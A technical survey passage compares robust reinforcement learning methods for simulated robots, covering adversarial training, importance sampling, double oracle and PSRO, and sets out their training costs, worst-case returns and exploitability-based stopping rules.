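SA-ATLA (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) alternates between training an adversary and training the policy. Each cycle runs one PPO round for each, with separate episodes and network updates.

The timings closely match this description. SA-ATLA took 2.53 hours in total. It spent 0.77 hours in the simulator, twice as long as SA-Reg (0.38 hours), and 1.73 hours on updates, 1.9 times as long as PPO.

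PA-ATLA trains the policy against a PA-AD attacker instead. Its updates took the same 1.73 hours, but its simulator time rose to 2.83 hours, probably because the software calculates a perturbation for the attacker's target action at every disturbed step. The total was 4.57 hours, nearly four times as long as PPO.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), which introduced PA-ATLA, presents it as the faster way to train a robust policy when computation is limited, arguing that a more efficient adversary removes the bottleneck in alternating training. On Ant, for example, PA-ATLA's adversary chooses 8 numbers at each step, while SA-ATLA's chooses 111. Even if PA-ATLA needs fewer training steps, it may not take fewer hours. At the speeds measured on HalfCheetah, it would save time only if it reached the same robustness in about 55% of the steps.

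Zhang and colleagues report that learning against a trained adversary typically takes more steps to converge, although their own runs converged reliably. The adversary also has its own learning rates and other settings to tune. Trying 10 settings for the policy with each of 10 for the adversary takes 100 training runs.

### Reusing ordinary trajectories

Andam and colleagues designed Advis to capture the long-term effect of perturbations without a second agent or an additional network. It relies on importance sampling, which uses data collected by one policy to estimate how another would perform.

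Suppose a car makes one decision. It steers correctly with probability 0.9, for a return of 10, and wrongly with probability 0.1, for a return of 0. The limits on the network show that a perturbation could lower the probability of steering correctly to 0.6. The average return under attack can be calculated from records of 100 undisturbed trips, 90 correct and 10 wrong. Under attack, correct trips would be 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3 as common and wrong ones 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 times as common. Weighting the returns by these ratios gives an average of (90 × 2/3 × 10 + 10 × 4 × 0) / 100 = 6.

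In a longer episode, Advis multiplies the ratios from successive actions:

weight = product over steps of (worst-case probability of the action / probability when the policy took it).

It uses RADIAL's calculation to get the worst-case probabilities, then trains the policy on PPO's loss plus a second loss based on the estimated worst-case return. One version of the second loss maximises this estimate, and two others reduce the gap between the estimate and the nominal return. None of the three versions was best on every robot.

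Products of many ratios are unstable. If every ratio is 0.95, the weight after 200 steps is about 0.00004, and if every ratio is 1.05, it is about 17,000. A few episodes can then determine the whole estimate. Advis limits this instability by increasing the perturbation budget gradually during training, computing weights over short windows of an episode, and using estimators that normalise the weights. Normalising reduces the variance but introduces some bias, and short windows limit how far ahead the estimate can account for accumulated perturbations. The records may also contain little data on the states that matter most, because a policy that walks well seldom visits the states an attack would push it into.

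### Training time and worst-case return on HalfCheetah

The table combines Andam and colleagues' training times with the lowest return that each policy received against their 2,328 attackers.

| Method | Training time | Time relative to PPO | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.18 h | 1.0 | not reported |
| Advis, near-equal batches | 1.67 h | 1.4 | 4,111 (from the faster version) |
| SA-Reg | 2.19 h | 1.9 | 3,796 |
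| RADIAL | 2.40 h | 2.0 | 4,028 |
| WocaR-RL | 2.49 h | 2.1 | −89 |
| SA-ATLA | 2.53 h | 2.1 | 343 |
| PA-ATLA | 4.57 h | 3.9 | 1,934 |

One method dominates another if it is at least as good in both training time and worst-case return and better in one of them. The cost-robustness frontier consists of the methods that no other method dominates. Of the five established methods, only SA-Reg and RADIAL are on it. WocaR-RL, SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA all took longer to train than RADIAL and had less than half its worst-case return.

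Along this frontier, the benefit of more training time can fall quickly. In separate tests by Nakanishi and colleagues with the same perturbation budget, an ordinary PPO policy on HalfCheetah had a worst-case return of −128. If PPO would have done about as badly here, SA-Reg raised the worst-case return by nearly 4,000 with an extra hour of training. RADIAL took 13 minutes longer than SA-Reg and added another 232. Training with PA-ATLA for two more hours would have lost about half of the total gain.

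When Advis is added, it is the only method on the frontier, but its position is uncertain because its return of 4,111 appears to come from a version that ran five simulated environments in parallel, while the other robust methods ran two. That version trained in 0.87 hours, less time than PPO, even though it does all of PPO's work and more, so larger batches and parallel simulation must explain at least part of its speed. Andam and colleagues therefore also timed the version in the table, whose batches are close in size to those of the other methods, but they don't report a separate return for it.

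Even the 1.67 hours may understate how long Advis takes. Advis computes the same kind of limits as RADIAL, yet this step took 0.36 hours, compared with 0.67 for RADIAL. Nothing in the algorithm explains the difference, so it probably comes from remaining differences in batch size or implementation. It would be safer to expect Advis to take about as long as SA-Reg or RADIAL.

Advis's lead in robustness over RADIAL on HalfCheetah is also small, at 83, while the standard deviations of the two policies' returns are 729 and 533. In the main comparison, Advis led more clearly on the other two robots, scoring 1,569 to SA-Reg's 1,129 on Hopper and 2,155 to PA-ATLA's 1,624 on Walker2d. When the researchers replaced PPO with another base algorithm and used only Robust SARSA attackers, Advis still came first on all three robots, but its lead on Hopper was only 996 to 992. The developers of Advis ran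 all these tests themselves, so the results need independent confirmation.

The published times cover only HalfCheetah. If the methods' relative times are similar on other robots, the frontier still changes from robot to robot. On Hopper, SA-Reg would dominate the other four established methods. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA had three times RADIAL's worst-case return, so an engineer choosing among the established methods would have a reason to use PA-ATLA even though it is the slowest.

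### Combined methods and the cost of tuning

To isolate the effect of each method, the comparison left out the SA-Reg penalty that earlier work often added to the others. In their paper on regularization, Andam and colleagues explain why the combination helps. They prove that

nominal return − worst-case return ≤ (RADIAL loss) / (1 − γ) + α × (SA-Reg penalty),

where the constant α grows with the largest advantage and with 1/(1 − γ)². Both terms have to be small for the limit to be useful, and training with RADIAL alone reduces only the first. A similar inequality links WocaR-RL's loss to the SA-Reg penalty. The results for the separate methods may therefore understate what engineers could get by combining them. The combination should also be cheap in RADIAL's case, because RADIAL already computes the limits that SA-Reg needs. Once SA-Reg had those limits, computing its own loss took only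 0.05 hours.

Searching for good settings also adds to the training time. For SA-Reg, Andam and colleagues searched over four values of κ, three learning rates and two values of another setting, which makes 24 combinations, or 72 if the policy and value networks had separate learning rates. At 2.19 hours per run, trying each combination once takes about 53 hours for 24 combinations or 158 hours for 72, and the researchers trained with three random seeds. The 13-minute difference between SA-Reg and RADIAL is small by comparison. A method that works with its default settings could take less time overall than a faster one that needs a long search.

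The paper on regularization proposes adjusting κ during training, which is meant to remove one of these searches. The algorithm raises κ when the estimated worst-case return falls below the engineer's chosen minimum and lowers κ otherwise. The minimum can also be the previous policy's worst-case return, so that each update aims to avoid lowering it. An engineer can interpret a minimum return more easily than κ, which has no direct meaning, but the algorithm enforces the minimum through approximations and cannot guarantee it.

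### Comparisons with unequal training

In other comparisons, the methods train for different numbers of steps. Nakanishi and colleagues trained the alternating methods for twice as many steps as PPO and added the SA-Reg penalty to most of these methods. The table shows the lowest average return under any attack, with millions of simulator steps in brackets.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
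|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with SA-Reg | 2,839 (5) | 1,528 (5) | 281 (5) | 3,196 (10) |
| WocaR-RL | 1,566 (2) | 1,575 (2) | 3,791 (2) | −637 (10) |
| SA-ATLA | 3,504 (10) | 1,806 (10) | 2,359 (10) | 2,408 (20) |
| PA-ATLA | 3,235 (10) | 1,020 (10) | 1,625 (10) | 2,700 (20) |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 (1) | 2,986 (0.5) | 4,981 (1.5) | 2,757 (3) |

On HalfCheetah, SA-ATLA with more training and the penalty did better than SA-Reg alone, the reverse of Andam and colleagues' result. This is some evidence that 2 million steps are too few for alternating training. On Ant, however, SA-Reg, with half as many steps, had a higher worst-case return than either alternating method. WocaR-RL did best among the PPO methods on Walker2d and worst on Ant. An engineer could not have predicted these rankings from the amount of training.

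VALT-SOFT is one of two versions of the method that derives its adversary from the controller's own estimates of future return. It builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. PPO discards its data after each round. Some of the saving in steps comes from SAC itself. On Hopper, ordinary SAC had a worst-case return of 2,979 after half a million steps, higher than any PPO method in the table. On HalfCheetah, its worst-case return was −51, so robust training was necessary there. Because SAC reuses its data, a run with a tenth of the steps doesn't necessarily take a tenth of the time.

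Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust and six ordinary algorithms under 220 kinds of disturbance, most of them different from the worst-case attacks above. On a scale where 0 and 100 are two reference returns for each task, the robust methods scored an average of 10.3 points higher than the ordinary ones at the mildest of four levels of disturbance and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. A PPO method combining alternating training with the SA-Reg penalty did best when observations or actions changed. When the dynamics changed or commands arrived late, the best method was domain randomization, which randomly varies physical properties such as friction between training episodes. It needs neither an adversary nor a worst-case calculation, so an engineer worried mainly about an inaccurate simulator has reason to try it first. Chen and colleagues trained each method for its usual number of steps,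 about 5 million for alternating training and 2 million for PPO, so some of the robust methods' advantage may come from the extra steps.

### Whether robust learning needs more samples in principle

SA-ATLA doubles the number of simulator steps because it alternates between training the controller and the adversary, not because robustness requires it. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and a suitably smoothed adversary, the adversary's estimate of future return is the negative of the controller's, so one estimate can serve both. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion for perturbed actions.

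For uncertain dynamics, theorists have compared the number of samples that robust and ordinary learning require. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, consider a problem with S states and A actions and a simulator that can sample the next state from any of them. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, learning a good ordinary policy to a fixed accuracy takes

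S × A / (1 − γ)³ samples.

Now let an adversary move up to a fraction q of the probability from some next states to others. Learning a good robust policy then takes

S × A / [(1 − γ)² × max(1 − γ, q)] samples,

which is never more than ordinary learning needs. With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.1, it is a tenth as many. An adversary that can divert a tenth of the probability to the worst state at every step reduces how much the distant future can differ between states, which leaves less to estimate.

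Even in this simplified setting, the number of samples robust learning needs depends on how the theory measures the change in dynamics. When Shi and colleagues limit the adversary by the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, robust learning can need far more samples than ordinary learning.

These formulas apply to finite sets of states and actions with uncertain dynamics, so they don't predict how long a neural network will take to learn to handle false observations. They also leave out the computation spent on each sample, which accounted for most of the extra time that SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL took on HalfCheetah.

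## Training against a growing set of adversaries

In alternating training, the controller faces only the current version of one adversary. It may lose its ability to handle disturbances the adversary has stopped using, and the adversary can then return to them. The double oracle method prevents this by keeping every controller and every adversary it has found. PSRO (Policy Space Response Oracles) extends the method to neural networks. GRAD, a training method from Liang and colleagues, applies PSRO to simulated robots.

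### The double oracle method

McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), introduced the method for a robot that has to cross a building without being seen. An opponent hides cameras that the robot cannot detect, so the robot has to choose its route in advance. There are too many routes to list. However, if the robot knew how likely each camera position was, an ordinary route planner could quickly find the best route. Such a procedure, which computes a best response to a fixed opponent, is called an oracle. The method uses one for each side:

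1. Start with one strategy for each side.
2. Fill in a payoff table with the return for every pairing of the strategies found so far.
3. Compute an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which each side may use only the strategies in the table. Each side's part of the equilibrium may be a mixture.
4. Compute each side's best response to the other's mixture, choosing from all possible strategies.
5. Add the new strategies to the table and return to step 2. Stop when neither best response improves on the restricted equilibrium.

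The returns from the two best responses in step 4 bound the value of the full game from above and below. The gap between these bounds is the exploitability, and McMahan and colleagues stop the algorithm when it falls below a chosen tolerance.

### Two rounds with a walking robot

Suppose a robot has four gaits and an adversary has four disturbances, with these average returns:

| Gait | Drag | Side push | Ice | Sensor noise |
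|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stride | 7 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Wide stance | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Crouch | 2 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Shuffle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Round 1 starts with one strategy per side, the robot's long stride and the adversary's drag, so this pair is the restricted equilibrium, with a return of 7. The robot's best response to drag is the wide stance, which raises the return to 8. The adversary's best response to the long stride is a side push, which lowers the return to 1. Exploitability is 8 − 1 = 7, and both new strategies are added to the table.

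In round 2, the robot can use the long stride or the wide stance, and the adversary can use drag or a side push. The wide stance is better against both disturbances, and the side push harms it more than drag does. The restricted equilibrium is therefore the wide stance against the side push, with a return of 6. The robot's best response is the crouch, which earns 7 against the side push, and the adversary's is ice, which lowers the wide stance's return to 2. Exploitability falls to 5.

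With these additions, each side has three strategies. In the new equilibrium, the robot splits its time equally between the wide stance and the crouch, and the adversary between drag and ice. The robot's mixture earns 5 against drag or ice and more against the other disturbances. No gait earns more than 5 against the adversary's mixture. Exploitability is therefore zero, and the method stops without adding the shuffle or sensor noise.

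If each side responded only to the other's latest strategy, this game would never settle. The adversary would respond to the wide stance with ice, the robot would then crouch, the adversary would switch to drag, and the robot would return to the wide stance.

The double oracle method searches for the best mixture, which may not include the best single controller. Here the method never found the shuffle, which guarantees a return of 4. None of the three gaits in the table guarantees more than 2, so an engineer who could install only one gait should choose the shuffle.

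### Replacing exact best responses with learned ones

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) introduced PSRO, which uses reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses. In each round, a new controller trains for many episodes against adversaries drawn at random from the current mixture, and a new adversary trains the same way against the controllers. PSRO then simulates the new pairings to estimate the missing entries in the payoff table.

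Each round therefore contains two reinforcement learning problems, and filling in the table takes further computation. After ten rounds that each add one policy per side, the table has 11 × 11 = 121 pairings. Simulating each pairing for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps would take 12.1 million steps, more than many of the robust training runs in the previous section used.

Lanctot and colleagues note that the learning step can be slow and each new policy may have to relearn basic behaviour from scratch, which for a robot could mean learning to walk again in every round. Their faster version fixes the number of rounds in advance and trains all the policies in parallel against slightly outdated copies of one another, which makes it a less exact form of PSRO. Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation PSRO requires. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience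 Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the experience it needs, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove its game simulations.

A controller trained against an equilibrium mixture may also never face some of the adversaries in the set. In the walking example, the adversary's final mixture never includes a side push, so a new controller trained against it might fall when first pushed from the side. Lanctot and colleagues address this by giving every policy in the set at least a small probability of selection, but the controller then no longer trains against the exact equilibrium.

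### Why the number of rounds varies so much

The number of rounds can be small because most strategies are never a best response to anything. A robot avoiding cameras, for example, never needs a route that goes in circles. McMahan and colleagues' method took between 14 and 47 rounds, and the number depended much more on how many camera placements the adversary could choose from than on the size of the map. With 32 possible placements, it took 14 or 15 rounds whether the map had 2,430 squares or 60,794. On the smallest map, increasing the placements from 32 to 328 raised the rounds from 15 to 47.

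Finding the robot's best responses took at least 90% of the running time, even though each search was fast. One problem took 18 seconds in total, compared with 8,713 seconds for solving the whole game at once, although the longer time was partly due to a shortage of memory. When each best response takes hours of reinforcement learning, even 15 rounds take a long time.

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in very large games, but prove that the number of rounds can grow exponentially. In their main example, each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number scores 1, or 2 if their number is higher by exactly one, and the other player loses the same amount. At equilibrium, both players pick n − 1.

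The double oracle method approaches this equilibrium by raising the highest number in the table by at most one each round. If the opponent picks 10, for example, the best response is 11, because 11 scores 2 and any higher number scores only 1. With twenty yes-or-no choices, which can encode about a million numbers in binary, the method would need about 350,000 rounds on average from a random start.

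Exploitability does not track progress in this game. Once both players have the same highest number, each could gain 2 by going one higher, so exploitability stays at 4 until both reach the game's top number, when it drops to zero.

This game is artificial, and robot control may be nothing like it. Liang and colleagues describe identifying the games in which the double oracle method beats the alternatives as an open problem. For some variants, the number of rounds provably grows at most polynomially with the size of the game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves. A robot that makes hundreds of decisions per episode would have a tree so large that this bound has little practical value.

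### Disturbances that change gradually

GRAD (Game-theoretic Response approach for Adversarial Defense) uses PSRO to train controllers against temporally coupled perturbations, which can change only gradually, as real wind does. The adversary must keep each perturbation within the budget ε and change it by at most ε̄ per step. If ε is 0.15 and ε̄ is 0.03, the adversary needs ten steps to move the error in a sensor reading from one extreme to the other, which would take only one step without the limit on change.

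Tightly limiting how much a perturbation can change between time steps can make a learned adversary more harmful, because it has fewer perturbations to search through. The limit also favours steady pressure in one direction, which can be harder for a robot to withstand than pushes that alternate between left and right. In Liang and colleagues' tests, a robot trained with WocaR-RL tended to fall to one side under such attacks.

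GRAD follows the steps of PSRO and uses PPO to train both the controller and the adversaries. The adversaries can perturb observations, actions or both. Both ε and ε̄ rise from zero to their full values over the first half of training. Every network has a memory of past inputs, which may help the controller infer a persistent disturbance.

### What GRAD gained in simulation

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. For each configuration they report the median of ten training runs, which does not show how badly the worst run did. They do not say whether they tested GRAD's final mixture of controllers or a single controller from it.

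Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the strongest baseline's. The baselines included WocaR-RL and two versions of PA-ATLA, one of which also trained against coupled attacks. On Humanoid with perturbed actions, GRAD led by 17% under standard attacks and 40% under coupled ones. Under coupled attacks on both observations and actions, GRAD led by at least 10% on every robot and by 30% on several.

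The lead was smaller under a variant of the coupled attack that applied the limit on change to the average of the past ten perturbations instead of the most recent one. The table shows the average returns.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR-RL | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
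| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead over the better baseline ranges from 5% on HalfCheetah to 36% on Humanoid and averages 19%. The HalfCheetah lead of 211 is smaller than the standard deviation of either method's returns (about 285). The evidence is stronger on Humanoid, where the lead of 719 is well over twice the standard deviations.

Liang and colleagues also changed the robots' physical properties after training. GRAD did at least as well as a method designed for uncertain dynamics, but training against coupled disturbances did not prepare it well for a partly disabled leg. Limiting the range of an actuator in HalfCheetah's back leg cut GRAD's return from 6,047 to 1,369. The other method's two versions did worse, at 1,143 and 768.

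### What the gain cost

Training GRAD took about 20 hours on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor, for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and about 40 hours for Ant and Humanoid. Ten runs on all five robots would take about 1,400 processor-hours for each type of attack. Because training took so long, Liang and colleagues chose GRAD's initial settings on a much simpler task, balancing a pendulum. They also say that GRAD may need several rounds to converge, which is a limitation where computing resources are scarce.

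The methods in the comparison were trained for different numbers of steps. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid. The ATLA baselines trained for 2 million or 10 million steps, depending on the difficulty of the task. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* had used 2 million steps on the simpler robots to test PA-ATLA with half its usual training or less. On those robots, GRAD therefore appears to have trained for five times as many steps as a baseline whose training was already reduced.

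GRAD's paper does not give the number of training steps for WocaR-RL, but *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), which introduced WocaR-RL, reports that the method used less than half as many steps as the alternating methods. The same four researchers developed PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL and worked on GRAD, so poor implementations of the baselines are unlikely to explain GRAD's lead. Longer training could explain part of it. Training PA-ATLA against coupled attacks for 10 million steps would show how much of the gain comes from keeping a growing set of adversaries.

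The paper does not report the baselines' training hours either. In Andam and colleagues' timings, PA-ATLA took 4.57 hours for 2 million steps on HalfCheetah. At that speed, 10 million steps would take about 23 hours, close to GRAD's 20. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed and the papers may count steps differently, but it suggests that GRAD takes longer mainly because it trains for more steps, and that each step takes about as long as in PA-ATLA.

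### The convergence argument

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium under certain assumptions. The tolerance τ is the most that either side should be able to gain by changing its strategy. GRAD measures exploitability with learned best responses, which may be weaker than exact ones. If each learned response comes within τ/4 of the exact one, the two errors add up to at most τ/2. So if the measured exploitability is below τ/2, the true exploitability is below τ.

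Suppose the tolerance is a return of 100. If each learned response is within 25 of the best possible and the measured exploitability is below 50, then the true exploitability is below 100. Neither side could therefore gain as much as 100 by changing its strategy.

The proof also has to show that GRAD eventually stops. If both new responses are already in the table, neither can improve on the restricted equilibrium, so the measured exploitability is zero or less and training ends. Every round that does not end training therefore adds at least one new policy. According to the proof, a finite number of steps per episode and a fixed number of discrete actions allow only finitely many deterministic policies. In the worst case, GRAD adds every one of these policies and the restricted game becomes the full game.

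A finite number of policies can still be enormous. A controller that chooses between two actions in each of 100 situations has 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, more than 10³⁰. The proof guarantees that training will end, but not that it will end within a useful time.

The experiments also do not meet the proof's assumptions. The robots' actions are continuous, so there are infinitely many possible policies, and the argument that GRAD must eventually stop does not apply. Continuous sensor readings would cause the same problem even if the actions were discrete. The finite-horizon assumption matters less, because simulated episodes normally have a step limit.

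The calculation with τ/4 and τ/2 does not depend on the number of actions, so it still holds for continuous control. But using it requires knowing that each learned response is within τ/4 of the best possible, and nobody can check this for a simulated robot because the exact best response is unknown.

Liang and colleagues do not report the number of rounds or a curve of measured exploitability during training, which would at least show whether exploitability was still falling when training stopped. So it is unclear whether GRAD needed all 20 or 40 hours, or whether longer training would have improved it further.

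### Later work on coupled attacks

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study coupled attacks in constrained reinforcement learning, where a controller has to keep a separate safety cost below a threshold. A robot incurs this cost when it enters a forbidden area, for example. In TCRL, the limit on how fast the perturbation p may change grows over time:

ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖, with α between 0 and 1.

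This lets an attack start gently and become more abrupt. As written, the limit never shrinks. With a budget of 0.15, a starting limit of 0.03 and α = 0.1, an attacker that always used its full budget would raise the limit to 0.30 after 18 steps. That is twice the budget, so the attack would no longer be coupled from then on.

TCRL trains a network to predict the worst-case safety cost, rather than training an adversary. The approach resembles WocaR-RL, which predicts the worst-case return. TCRL also constrains how rewards correlate over time and how their distribution changes, which is meant to stop an attacker from learning the reward pattern. The paper defines the worst-case cost using the most costly action that a perturbation could induce, but its formula for training the network uses the least costly one. The formula may contain a misprint, but if the code follows it, the network underestimates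 the worst case.

Xu and colleagues tested TCRL on two simulated robots, a ball and a car, which had to circle a hazard or run between two boundaries. The table compares TCRL's average safety costs with those of a controller trained against an attacker that maximises cost. Lower costs are better. The last two columns give the highest cost under any of four attacks.

| Task | TCRL, coupled attack | Baseline, coupled attack | TCRL, highest | Baseline, highest |
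|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 3.84 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 25.32 |
| Ball-Run | 1.56 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 29.32 |
| Car-Circle | 2.38 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 5.38 |
| Car-Run | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

TCRL had the lower cost under the coupled attack on all four tasks. Under the most damaging of the four attacks, it was better with the ball but worse with the car.

The coupled attack may have been weak. The attacker tried to lower the reward and raise the safety cost, giving the cost less weight than the reward. On every task, TCRL earned more reward under this attack than with no attack, and the reward rose much more than the cost. On Car-Run, the reward rose from 760 to 900 while the cost rose from 0 to 0.18. The attacker would apparently have met its own objective better by leaving the observations unchanged. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to TCRL's cautious strategy, but these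 results don't show how TCRL would perform under a worst-case attack.

Xu and colleagues do not compare TCRL with GRAD or report training times, so their results cannot show which method gains more robustness per hour of training. No one appears to have published an independent retest of GRAD either. Nakanishi and colleagues left GRAD out of their 2025 comparison, and Andam and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

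Retesting matters because baseline results vary widely between papers. WocaR-RL's worst-case return on HalfCheetah is 2,270 in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), 1,566 in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests and −89 in Andam and colleagues' tests. A method's percentage lead over WocaR-RL could therefore change greatly if another group used its own training runs and attackers.

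## Choosing how much exploitability to accept

An engineer can choose an acceptable level of exploitability, δ, in advance and stop training when measured exploitability falls to δ, instead of training for a fixed number of steps. McMahan and colleagues' double oracle method stops this way, in a game small enough to compute exact best responses. The rule is less reliable with neural networks, because measured exploitability may be far below the true value.

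### What stopping at δ guarantees

If a controller π and its training adversary have a true exploitability of at most δ, the controller's gap is also at most δ:

W(π) ≥ v\* − δ.

No adversary that the threat model permits can push the controller's average return more than δ below the value of the game, v\*.

The level δ also limits how much further training could raise the guarantee. If a controller's worst-case return is 4,800 and its exploitability is 200, no controller can guarantee more than 5,000. The worst-case return alone would not show whether another week of training might raise the guarantee by 50 or by 2,000. An engineer who needs a guarantee of only 4,500 can stop training once the worst-case return reaches that level and ignore exploitability.

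Measured exploitability can be much lower than true exploitability, because both best responses are learned and may fall short of the best possible. Stopping when the measured value reaches half the intended level, as Liang and colleagues do in their proof, allows for small shortfalls but not for one as large as in Andam and colleagues' Walker2d tests.

The guarantee does not cover perturbations outside the threat model, such as the partly disabled leg that GRAD handled badly. It also does not ensure that v\* is acceptable. Even a controller with zero exploitability may be unable to cross a bridge if the adversary can corrupt every observation.

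### Equal exploitability, different crash rates

Suppose a trip scores at most 100, a trip that ends in a crash scores 0, and the value of the game is 96. Controller C slows down in strong wind, never crashes and guarantees an average of 94. Controller D keeps its speed, crashes on 6% of trips under the worst attack and also guarantees an average of 94. Both have a gap of 2, so a stopping rule with δ = 2 accepts either one.

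The guarantee does place a limit on the crash rate. If a trip without a crash earns at most R_max and a crash earns R_crash, then

crash rate ≤ (R_max − v\* + δ) / (R_max − R_crash).

Here the limit is (100 − 96 + 2) / 100, or 6%. Training until δ = 0 would lower it only to 4%, because the rest comes from the difference between 100 and the value of the game, 96.

A heavier crash penalty lowers the crash rate that δ allows. If a crash earned −900 and the best controller could still guarantee 96, the limit at δ = 2 would be 6 / 1,000, or 0.6%. But rare crashes with large penalties make the average return harder to measure. At a crash rate of 0.6%, the standard error of the average over 1,000 trips is about 2.4, which is larger than δ. Reducing it to 0.5 would take about 24,000 trips. An engineer who cares about crashes should therefore set a separate limit on the crash rate.

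### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget ε defines the game between the controller and the adversary, and δ sets how close training must get to that game's equilibrium. A larger budget gives the adversary more options, so v\* cannot rise as ε increases.

A controller trained to a δ of 50 against weak disturbances may therefore do worse in a storm than one trained to a δ of 200 against strong disturbances. Engineers have to choose ε based on the conditions they expect before they can interpret a value of δ. Shrinking ε to make δ easier to reach would only remove the harder disturbances from the guarantee.

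### How often to update the adversary

Engineers also choose how much training the adversary gets. *Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization* (Kim and Shibuya, 2026) measures the effect of this choice in the Hopper task, using AR-DDPG, which trains a controller and an adversary in alternation. The robot carries out a blend of 90% of the controller's action and 10% of the adversary's.

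Updating the adversary once for every ten controller updates took 3.67 seconds per 1,000 steps. Updating both equally often took 6.54 seconds, or 78% longer. Over a million steps, that is 109 minutes instead of 61. The faster setting produced a controller that was less robust to changes in the robot's body mass, which the researchers varied from 0.1 to 2.1 times its normal value.

Kim and Shibuya's own method, EAR-DDPG, replaces the adversary network with the critic, a network that DDPG already trains to predict the return after each action. At each state, the method compares the critic's predictions for possible adversarial actions and picks the action with the lowest predicted return. It considers only extreme actions, in which every component is at its minimum or maximum. Hopper's actions have three components, so there are 2³ = 8 candidates, which a processor can evaluate in parallel.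 Training took 3.69 seconds per 1,000 steps, about the same as the low-compute setting, and the controller was nearly as robust as with equal updates.

The case for checking only extremes depends on the adversary's share of the action being small. Over a small range, the critic's prediction is close to a straight line or a simple curve. A straight line is lowest at one end, and so is a curve that bends downwards, as this one should around an action that the controller chose to maximise the prediction. The paper calls this curve convex, but a convex curve bends upwards and can be lowest in the middle, so "convex" is probably a mistake for "concave".

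The number of candidates doubles with each additional component. Ant has eight components and needs 256 candidates per state, while Humanoid has 17 and needs 2¹⁷ = 131,072. A batch of 256 Humanoid states therefore requires more than 33 million evaluations. Kim and Shibuya tested only Hopper, and their method is unlikely to save time on Humanoid without a shortcut. If the prediction is nearly linear, one shortcut is to use the sign of its slope in each component to identify the worst extreme without a search.

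The update ratio can also distort a stopping rule. An adversary that trains only a tenth as often may lag behind the controller and do less damage. If the engineer measures exploitability with that adversary, the run with fewer adversary updates may reach δ sooner because its adversary is weaker. A fair comparison would train new adversaries against each finished controller for the same length of time. Kim and Shibuya present robustness to mass changes as heat maps and do not report worst-case returns, so readers cannot tell from their results how much exploitability the extra 48 minutes removed.

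### How rational to make the adversary

An adversary can also be imperfect by design. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, start with an adversary that acts at random and gradually make it more rational, meaning more likely to choose the most harmful disturbance. Their method is called QARL (Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). In its simplest form, the adversary chooses each disturbance with a probability proportional to

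exp(−J / T),

where J is the controller's return under that disturbance and T is the temperature. Take steering controller A from the wind example, which earns 2 in gusts and 10 in steady wind. At a very high temperature, the adversary chooses each about half the time. At T = 8 it chooses gusts 73% of the time, and at T = 1 almost always. As T approaches zero, its choice becomes a best response.

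At T = 8, controller A earns about 4.2 on average, but its worst-case return is 2. If training stopped at this temperature, measuring exploitability with the same adversary would therefore underestimate it. Reddi and colleagues avoid this in their tests by training a new adversary against each finished controller.

QARL lowers the temperature at a pace that depends on the controller's estimated return. In each round it draws several temperatures from a probability distribution and trains both players at each one. It then shifts the distribution towards zero if the return stays above a chosen floor. If the return falls below the floor, the temperature stays the same or rises. The floor prevents training from collapsing, but it does not measure how far the controller is from equilibrium.

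Across 15 simulated control tasks, QARL's average performance was 4.2% higher than that of SAC trained without an adversary. It was 48.7% higher when the researchers changed properties such as mass and friction. Pinto and colleagues' original adversarial method performed 5.7% worse than SAC on average but 10.1% better when those properties changed.

Reddi and colleagues also used the same automatic schedule to raise the adversary's maximum force (its perturbation budget) during training, instead of its rationality. These controllers did 14.7% worse than SAC on average and 3.3% worse under changed conditions. The way the adversary gains strength therefore seems to matter a good deal, but the researchers designed both methods, so independent tests would be more convincing. They suggest that QARL saves time and energy, but they compared the methods after the same 200 rounds, not by how long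 each took to reach a given level of robustness.

### When exploitability rises between rounds

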